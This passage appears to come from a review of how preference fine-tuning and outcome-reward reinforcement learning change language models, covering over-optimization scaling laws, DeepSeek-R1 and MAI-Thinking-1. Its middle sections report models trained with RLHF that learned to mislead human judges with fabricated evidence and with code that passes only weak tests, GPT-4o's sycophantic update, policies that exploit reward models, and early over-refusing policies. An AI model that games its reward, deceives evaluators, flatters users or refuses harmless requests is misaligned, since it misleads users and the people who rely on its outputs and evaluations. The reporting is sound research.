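The judge, using the prompt from the LIMA paper, overwhelmingly preferred the model that got most of the problems wrong. A win rate like LIMA's therefore can't show whether capabilities stayed the same.

The team also varied the number of examples. After about 100 examples, the models had learned the required format, much as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number grew into the thousands. Accuracy followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Every tenfold increase in data therefore multiplied accuracy by the same factor, 10^(1/b). Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

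Their experiments used SFT on worked solutions, so they show what more training can do but provide little evidence about preference fine-tuning. They also don't establish that the model learned new reasoning, because a base model that solves a problem once in twenty tries might learn from the examples to solve it every time.

Some more direct evidence comes from models trained as assistants. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated simple restyling of token choices from the other changes such training makes, and added only the restyling to the base model. This was enough to make the model's answers safe and non-toxic, but it still scored below the fully aligned model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

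In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), preference training itself coincided with a large gain for a Llama 3 8B model. After PPO, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.8% to 73.9% when it wrote out its reasoning, but slipped from 12.2% to 11.0% when it had to answer immediately. Sampling error on the test's 1,319 problems is only a point or two, so the first change is too big to be noise. PPO may have taught the model to write fuller solutions, or just solutions whose answers were easier to extract, but the model's ability to get the answer in one step had not improved.

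Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and that its supporters have cited three different kinds of evidence: how few examples the training needs, how few parameters it has to change, and how much prompting can do without any training. The paper proposes a single measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to a pretrained model makes that program much shorter. This version is testable but weaker, because even a short program can make the difference between a model failing at a task and succeeding.

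### Refusals, length and variety

Models can learn to refuse from very little data. LIMA's training set had only 13 examples with harmful or toxic requests, yet Zhou and colleagues found that the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the bad intent was implicit. Refusing only when appropriate is harder. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes. To correct such behavior, OpenAI used GPT-4 to classify answers against a written rubric, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

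Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in the preference data. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on judgments of helpfulness, it did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find less harmful. A model trained only on judgments of harmlessness also did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find more helpful. Training on both kinds of judgment together largely solved this problem, especially in larger models.

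Preference fine-tuning can also make a model hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. A reward model can also encourage longer answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a reward model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes led to longer and worse answers.

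RLHF also makes a model's answers less varied. Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning typically concentrated probability on a narrower set of outputs. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. Narrower answers could lower pass@k at large k, because repeated attempts would tend to fail in the same way, but this did not happen in Bai and colleagues' programming test. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* likewise found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information, so a model can lose variety in wording without losing solutions.

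### Higher approval without more correct answers

When people judge answers under time pressure, a model's answers can win more approval because they are right more often or because their errors are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers to test which happens.

In the first task, Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team fine-tuned the model on human examples and then applied PPO with one of two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it gave a point to any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people judging such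 programs usually wrote a few simple tests of their own.

The team then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 computer science and engineering students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced each answer. The correctness of the answers barely improved, but the judges approved them more often in all three experiments.

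| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first experiment, the judges were less accurate than a coin flip after RLHF. Less effort doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, since judges used the full three minutes on the arguments both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. In each experiment, at least 71% of judges made more errors, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result either.

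Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward, they were consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read because they had a more complicated structure and fewer helper functions. They could also pass every test the judges wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of them but failed the judge's first test.

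A control run used actual correctness as the reward in the same kind of training. Accuracy improved, and judges mistook wrong answers for correct ones far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than PPO, was the cause. The programming experiment complicates the contrast between preferences and checks, because it shows that a weak check can have the same effect as a flawed judge. Its reward came from running tests, without a reward model, yet its approval gap was the largest of the three.

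The study used 7B models, and its judges had little time and could only accept or reject an answer. The effect could be smaller with experts who have more time, or larger with a stronger model. But the conditions are not unusually harsh, since many of the votes companies use to rank chatbots come from anonymous users who spend a minute or less on each.

In a related failure, OpenAI released an update on April 25, 2025 that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.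 The update had done well in automatic tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went ahead. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. But relying on user approval, both in training and in the trials before release, was not enough to catch a problem that was obvious within days.

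### Following instructions as a capability

Preference fine-tuning still changes more than a model's style. The experiments that recover an assistant's behavior from a base model all supply carefully styled examples, a long prompt or hints about the answer, which an ordinary user does not. Preference fine-tuning, together with SFT, removes the need for that help. Ouyang and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could answer a question about a piece of code about half the time, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT did. For someone who asks once, in plain words, a model that does the task reliably is more capable than one that does it only sometimes, a difference that would be measured in math as a gain in pass@1.

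The French stories and Bai and colleagues' programming results suggest that the improvement carries over to tasks outside the preference data. Training on preference pairs also raised benchmark scores in the open Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes. The improvement helps with training on checked results too, because the verifier has to be able to find the model's final answer.

A program can check some parts of instruction following, such as the number of paragraphs or the absence of a forbidden word, but not whether a model has worked out what a vague request means. InstructGPT still struggled when a request combined several explicit constraints, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

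## Why do the returns to preference fine-tuning diminish?

A model trained on preferences usually improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and with enough training its answers can get worse. The main reason is over-optimization. Early in training, most changes that raise the reward model's score also improve the answers. Once the model has made the easy improvements, more of each rise in the score comes from exploiting the reward model's errors. Several studies have measured how soon this happens and how much a better reward model delays it.

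### The over-optimization law

Measuring over-optimization directly would mean paying people to judge thousands of answers at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then used PPO to train a policy against a proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the policy's gold score.

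The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. It closely followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start of reinforcement learning, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. α reflects how much the policy gains as it moves away from the starting model, and β reflects how much of that gain it loses by moving further. The formula probably fails when d is very close to zero, where its slope approaches infinity.

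If α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the gold score has risen by 2.6 at d = 5. The gain peaks at about 3.1 near d = 10.3, so the second half of the distance to the peak adds only 0.5. The gain falls to 2.0 at d = 20, and near d = 28 the policy is no better than the model it started from.

In general, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. Because β is in the exponent, a modest change in β moves the peak a lot. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 raises the peak from 3.1 to 5.0 and moves it to about d = 20. In the experiments, as the proxy reward models grew, α stayed nearly constant and β fell smoothly, so larger reward models gave higher peaks.

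The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Here the gold score followed a slightly different formula, d(α − βd). They chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues explain the two constants by two kinds of error. The first is noise, where the proxy score equals the true score plus an unrelated random error. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed and vary equally, the true score rises only half as much as the proxy score. But it still rises, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls.

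The fall requires a different kind of error, in which the proxy stops tracking quality on answers unlike its training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The researchers expect this kind of error to account for most of β.

A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score in these experiments. At any given distance, the score was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect was much like stopping training early. This result may depend on the training settings. In a comparison of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

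DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far each model could move from its starting point, and GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning fitted them well. Models with a loose limit peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO.

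A DPO-trained model's probabilities imply a reward for each answer. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of this reward at picking the preferred summary was not clearly related to win rate. A developer watching only the training statistics would therefore not notice the decline in win rate.

### The split-data experiment

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimization using real human choices. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against the first reward model and used the second only as a check. The two models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policies' answers higher than the second did, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit errors specific to the first model. The effect was weaker with larger reward models.

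This experiment doesn't show when the answers stopped improving. It may also understate the problem, since both reward models learned from the same kind of data and could share mistakes that the comparison would miss.

Training can also overshoot on one goal while falling short on another. Earlier in the project, many of the Anthropic policies gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the very top of the range in the training data, but their helpfulness scores had not. Refusing is easy to learn and hard to improve on, so the policies had little more to learn from further harmlessness training. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

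Comparisons also become harder as the model improves. A later reward model from the same project picked the preferred answer 74% of the time when the answers came from the earliest models, 70% when they came from best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Early plateaus in larger models

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether RLHF can use more compute. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models, using policies and reward models with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they started from a 9B SFT model and varied the size of the reward model and the number of answers the policy sampled for each prompt. The table gives average scores after PPO on five benchmarks of math, science, programming and general knowledge.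 The average before PPO was 50.7.

| Reward model | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |

With the smaller reward model and four answers per prompt, RLHF added only 1.6 points. Increasing the number of answers to sixteen added another 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. The biggest improvements came from increasing the number of answers from one to four. GRPO gave similar results, with a best average of 53.9. The average understates the gains on reasoning a little because it includes MMLU, where PPO slightly lowered the score in every setting. On MATH, PPO raised the score from 48.2 to between 51.4 and 53.5.

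More training on new prompts did not help much either. The team collected over 200,000 prompts and tracked the policy as it trained on them. The reward rose steadily, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then barely changed.

Larger policies gained less. With a 32B reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning benchmarks was 4.4% for the 9B policy and 1.9% for the 200B policy. This may be partly because larger models start with higher scores and have less room to improve. A 32B reward model may also be poor at judging the answers of a much larger policy.

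These results are often useful as evidence about RLHF, but Hou and colleagues trained their reward model on more than human preferences. For math and code, they trained it to predict whether each answer was correct, then used that prediction as the policy's reward without checking the answer directly. The early plateau therefore shows a limit of learned rewards, including those learned from correctness labels, and can't be attributed to human preferences alone.

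The reward model wasn't the only bottleneck. Using it to choose the best of several answers raised accuracy on reasoning tasks much more than training the policy against it did. The reward model could pick out good answers that the policy still didn't produce reliably after PPO, so a better training algorithm might have gained more from the same reward.

A larger reward model helped consistently in math, science and programming, where the labels recorded correctness. But on the general chat questions in AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well models serve users, the smaller reward model produced better policies. The team suggests that the larger one may have fitted noise in the preference data.

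### More prompts, worse results

A ByteDance study found that adding data can make the problem worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to a set of 1 million. The policy trained on the larger set did no better overall, and its test scores declined after about 3,500 steps.

To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards. Their main reward came from a generative reward model, a language model that judges answers by writing text instead of outputting a single score from an added layer. It compared each answer with a reference and gave 0.5 if it judged them equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known solution. For most other tasks, it was the best of several answers from the SFT model, as picked by an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. On about 90%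 of the new prompts, the policy's answers scored above 0.5, which would mean that they were better than the references. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the score without making the answer better. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy could still improve and was less likely to be exploiting the reward. They also put coding and math prompts first. Together, these changes raised the larger model's overall score in human evaluations from 64.4 to 67.6. Performance fell when they kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. But the larger shares also included prompts with higher scores, where exploitation was more common, so the drop doesn't prove that quantity itself was harmful.

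The researchers also followed tasks with different kinds of reward.

| Source of the reward | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|
| Verifier, such as a program's unit tests | Throughout training |
| Generative reward model with known solutions | Until about step 2,800 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, or a generative one without known solutions | Until about step 2,100, then a decline |

One would expect this order if reward quality sets the limit. However, the tasks also differed, since the verifiers scored problems such as programming and the weakest rewards covered work such as creative writing. Models might be able to keep improving for longer at programming than at creative writing, whatever the reward.

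### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Later work has tested how far larger reward models and more labels can push the limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. They modeled the true quality of answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and proved that the average gain can't exceed:

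σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and its starting model, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. A policy can't gain much if it stays close to its starting model, however good the reward is, or if it is trained on few comparisons, however far it moves.

Draws from a bell curve illustrate the first limit. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Each additional tenfold increase in the search adds less. Some flattening would therefore occur even with a perfect reward, although such a reward would not cause the later decline.

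The second limit also grows very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, a developer with 300,000 comparisons would need 90 billion to increase it by 41%.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but returns fall steeply under both. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples, and didn't train a policy.

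Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. They used generative reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare pairs of new stories from the policy, then applied DPO to these pairs. A 32B model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold judge. For a 4B policy, larger reward models gave better results, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. The average gold Elo rating of the five best checkpoints was 1,467 with a 4B reward model, 1,513 with an 8B one and 1,630 with a 14B one.

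The team also weakened the KL penalty by reducing DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.002, and the best gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100. At β = 0.1, the penalty limited the policy's improvement long before the reward model's errors could. Some preference training may therefore look limited only because developers stopped it early or used a strong KL penalty.

But the gold rating did not capture everything a reader would care about. In one setting with a high gold rating, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

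The study also found that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict predicted the gold judge's choices more accurately than those that answered immediately, but the models that answered immediately produced policies with higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even within one reasoning model's training, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed test set of human-written stories may not carry over to the policy's own stories, which change throughout training. The advantage of immediate answers is less certain, because the gold judge also answered immediately and may have shared the same biases. When a different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained with immediate verdicts in 42 of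 them, which is close to an even split.

### Pretraining on preferences

Another approach is to give the reward model its own large pretraining stage. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. The results depended on what the reward models were used to judge.

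- **Flawed answers:** On tests with deliberate errors or well-written but irrelevant answers, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- **Correct answers:** On tests of math, code and knowledge, the 72B model improved consistently with more data, while the 1.5B model did not improve on any of them.
- **People's preferences:** On Chatbot Arena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's judgments, more data did not reduce the loss at any size.

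Style seems to explain part of the third result. As training continued, the reward models relied less on length and formatting, while Arena voters and GPT-4 still responded to both. When the researchers corrected for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help.

The benefit persisted after further training on human preferences. After training on 7,000 expert comparisons, the 72B model picked the correct math answer 77.2% of the time with the StackExchange stage and 69.9% without it. The stage raised accuracy on Arena votes only from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons instead of 7,000, it added 3.7 points in math and 0.8 points on Arena votes. When Alibaba used the pretrained reward model in its own RLHF, scores on its internal tests rose by 4% to 8%.

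*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports smooth scaling. Its reward models learn during pretraining to distinguish the outputs of different policies, and their validation loss falls as a power law in both model size and compute. This makes improvement in reward models more predictable, but in the creative-writing results, better scores on a fixed test did not guarantee a better policy.

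### Fresh labels during training

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes, by collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers. The new data covers the answers on which the old reward model was unreliable, so it addresses the cause of the decline that the over-optimization law describes.

The law gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes:

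R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak is then k times as high and k times as far away. With the earlier values of α and β, four rounds would raise the peak from 3.1 to about 12.4. Gao and colleagues note that this can hold only up to some number of rounds. Fresh labels leave α unchanged, so they don't remove the losses from random noise.

Bai and colleagues used this method at Anthropic, updating their models roughly every week. To separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels, they trained two 52B policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from early models, and the other was an even mixture of early data, data from best-of-n sampling and data from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so including newer answers made the same number of labels more useful.

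The gains don't keep adding up as neatly as the formula predicts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7B gold model for the labels, a 410M policy and even smaller reward models. Over-optimization decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the improvements shrank after the third round. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the SFT model was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from early over-optimization. The models were tiny by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may differ in practice.

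### How far the ceiling can move

Preference training kept helping for longer with larger reward models in the gold-model experiments, with fresh labels at Anthropic and with a 14B judge in creative writing. Karpathy's description of RLHF as a thin stage fits how labs used it with the reward models they had, but these results don't support a fixed limit on how much compute it can use.

Raising the ceiling is expensive, however, and better reward models can't correct every error. Experiments with a gold model treat its choices as the truth, so they leave out any gap between what labelers choose and what they want. A reward model that perfectly predicted the choices of the hurried judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments would still reward convincing mistakes. Avoiding this requires better judgments, for example from experts with more time or from people who can check the facts.

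How much a larger reward model helps therefore depends on the task. WorldPM suggests that when answers are right or wrong, reward models can keep getting better at recognizing the right ones, which makes them work more like verifiers. A larger model helps less when the goal is to please people, because labelers often disagree, which leaves no shared preference for it to learn.

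## How much capability has outcome-reward reinforcement learning added?

The gains on competition math have been very large. In January 2025, DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. In June 2026, Microsoft reported 97.0% on a later AIME for a model it had trained to reason without imitating another company's model. Both results are pass@1, so they don't show whether the base models could already have found the answers if given many tries.

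### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is a useful case because DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to a base model. That model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no instructions about how to reason.

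The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more compute and complicated the process.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the full run of 10,400 steps involved about 5.3 million attempts. On AIME 2024, the average number of correct answers out of 30 rose from fewer than 5 to more than 23, a gain far too large to be noise even on such a small test. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

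The model's answers also grew longer throughout training, although the reward didn't favor length. The model used hundreds or thousands of tokens on a problem, checking its steps and trying other approaches. DeepSeek had limited attempts to 32,768 tokens, and when it doubled the limit at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. Part of the gain therefore came from doing more work on each question, which gives users better answers but takes more compute for each one.

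DeepSeek highlights a moment midway through training when its model, solving an equation with nested square roots, interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the first step. Around that time, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Nobody had trained the model on examples of going back over its work this way after pretraining.

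However, the model had probably seen similar reasoning during pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's data included a large volume of reasoning, and that some web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says it did not add these answers deliberately, but they make it hard to tell whether reinforcement learning produced the habit or made an existing one more frequent.

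DeepSeek reports a single starting score of 15.6%, and a different prompt might have produced a higher one. The paper also doesn't describe a control run with random rewards. Such rewards produced almost three quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500. Some of R1-Zero's 62-point gain may therefore have come from learning to use the template. But a low starting score can't explain the trained model's score of 77.9%.

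### What each stage added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and answering general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, alternating SFT with reinforcement learning, and published scores after each stage. The scores below are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating, which works like an Elo rating.

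| Benchmark | First SFT | Reasoning RL | Second SFT | Final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (math) | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
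| ArenaHard (win rate) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems added 15 to 16 points on the two math tests and 6 on LiveCodeBench. It barely changed instruction following, and win rates on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard moved in opposite directions. The final stage, which used preference rewards in its last 400 steps, added less than 2 points in math but about 25 on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, so each kind of reward mostly improved what it measured.

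The Codeforces rating fits this pattern less well. It rose by 283 points in the final stage, compared with 153 in the reasoning stage, even though DeepSeek describes that final stage's gains in code and math as marginal. Rule-based rewards for code continued throughout the final stage and may have caused the rise, but the published scores don't separate their effect from that of the preference rewards.

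The first column shows the model after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on only thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. This supervised fine-tuning raised the AIME 2024 score from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%. Imitation thus added 43 points, and the reinforcement learning that followed added 15. R1-Zero gained 62 points from the same base model without supervised fine-tuning, so two very different routes led to similar scores.

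### Passing on the gain by imitation

Smaller models can also acquire much of this ability by imitation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, which then reasoned better than the standard instruction-tuned versions of the same models. DeepScaleR and the three Open-RS models were all trained from one of these distilled models. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the four, only DeepScaleR clearly improved on the distilled model.

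A high score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a model was trained with reinforcement learning, because it may have been trained on the outputs of another model that was.

DeepSeek argues that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn, because people tend to write down only the finished argument. A model trained with outcome rewards generates long solutions that include these steps, and a verifier can pick out the ones that end in a correct answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce training data that barely existed before. Other models can learn by imitating these solutions, but some model must first become capable enough to generate them.

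### A base model with little model-written text

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a cleaner test of what reinforcement learning can do without such a teacher. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. The team pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, did not deliberately include text generated by language models, and filtered out the AI-written text it could detect in its sources. The team then started reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that had not been trained on reasoning traces, the long records of a model working through a problem.

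Microsoft AI's reasons were partly practical. Its *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) argues that a model trained to imitate another remains tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations, but doesn't test this against a distilled version of the same model.

The checkpoint had already been trained on reasoning, though. After pretraining, the team mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens, 55% of them code and 35% math and science, and favored documents with structured reasoning and analysis. The data therefore included many textbooks and worked solutions written by people. Some AI-written text had probably slipped through too, since the web pages ran up to September 2025. But the team had not deliberately trained the model on another reasoning model's trial and error.

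The restriction also applied only to the text used before reinforcement learning. Language models helped build the problems for that later training by extracting questions from documents, rewriting them and rating their difficulty.

### The STEM climb

Microsoft calls its reinforcement learning runs "climbs". It trained three specialists from the mid-trained model: one for science, math and competitive programming (STEM), one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It trained all three with the same modified version of GRPO, but with different prompts and rewards.

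The STEM climb was the longest and drew on more than 5 million problems from textbooks, papers, forums, competitions and commercial suppliers. Depending on the problem, answers were checked by an algebra program, a set of test cases or an AI judge that compared the model's answer with the known one. The team converted most multiple-choice questions to an open format, because lucky guesses would have made the reward unreliable. To catch errors in the answer key, the team looked for problems where its strongest solver usually disagreed with the key. It gave a judge both answers without labeling their sources, and dropped the problem if the judge chose the solver's.

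For each problem, training then followed three steps.

1. The model made 16 attempts. The system discarded the problem unless between 5% and 80% were correct, which means between 1 and 12 of them.
2. If the problem passed, the model produced a full group of 128 attempts. The system used the group only if between 10% and 80% were correct, which means between 13 and 102.
3. GRPO compared each attempt with the group average and adjusted the model.

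A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing the first filter and almost no chance of passing the second. So although a large group can catch rare successes, Microsoft did not use it to learn from them. A hard problem became useful only once the model had improved enough to solve it fairly often. The first filter avoided making 128 attempts on unsuitable problems, and the second removed groups with too little contrast between right and wrong answers.

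The team applied the same idea to answer length. It first limited attempts to 8,000 tokens, since a weak model rarely benefits from long reasoning, and then doubled the limit in stages to 128,000. Until the last stage, it also subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

penalty = 0.25 × share of attempts that were correct × (length / maximum length)

An answer half as long as the limit lost 0.1 points if the model solved the problem 80% of the time, but only 0.0125 points if it solved it 10% of the time. This encouraged short answers to easy problems while still allowing long reasoning on hard ones.

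A long run can also fail because the model's answers become too random, or so uniform that there is nothing new to reinforce. The team monitored entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The system raised GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability could increase when entropy was too low, and lowered it when entropy was too high.

### Collapses and self-distillation

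Even so, some runs collapsed. Microsoft used one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same text. These differences added up over long answers and could eventually destabilize training. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps before the scores fell.

The team's solution was self-distillation. They collected answers the model had generated during reinforcement learning, used them for SFT on a fresh mid-trained checkpoint, and then resumed reinforcement learning from there. SFT on about a million reasoning traces was enough to match the performance of the model that had generated them. Traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the final one alone, possibly because they were more varied.

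Training on a mixture that included traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on successful traces alone, and the team used only successful traces because it had more than enough of them. Self-distillation also supports the point about imitation drawn from DeepSeek's work, since SFT reproduced gains that had taken a long run of reinforcement learning to find.

### Final scores and what else changed

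The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench. It also scored 84.9% on the February 2026 round of HMMT, a student math competition held after Microsoft stopped collecting web pages for pretraining. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain the high math scores as a whole.

The size of the gain is less certain than for R1-Zero, because Microsoft AI gives only the final AIME 2025 score as a number and shows the climb in a chart whose axis runs from 20% to 100%. The team describes the improvement as log-linear over thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points, so each point takes more training than the last.

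Microsoft AI illustrates what improved during training with an AIME problem that asks for the sum of the three values of k for which a function reaches its minimum at exactly two positive numbers. An early version of the model guessed where the minimum might be and arrived at 704. A later version derived four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), checked each one, excluded 512 because one of its two minimum points was negative, and gave the correct answer of 240. Microsoft AI selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this well.

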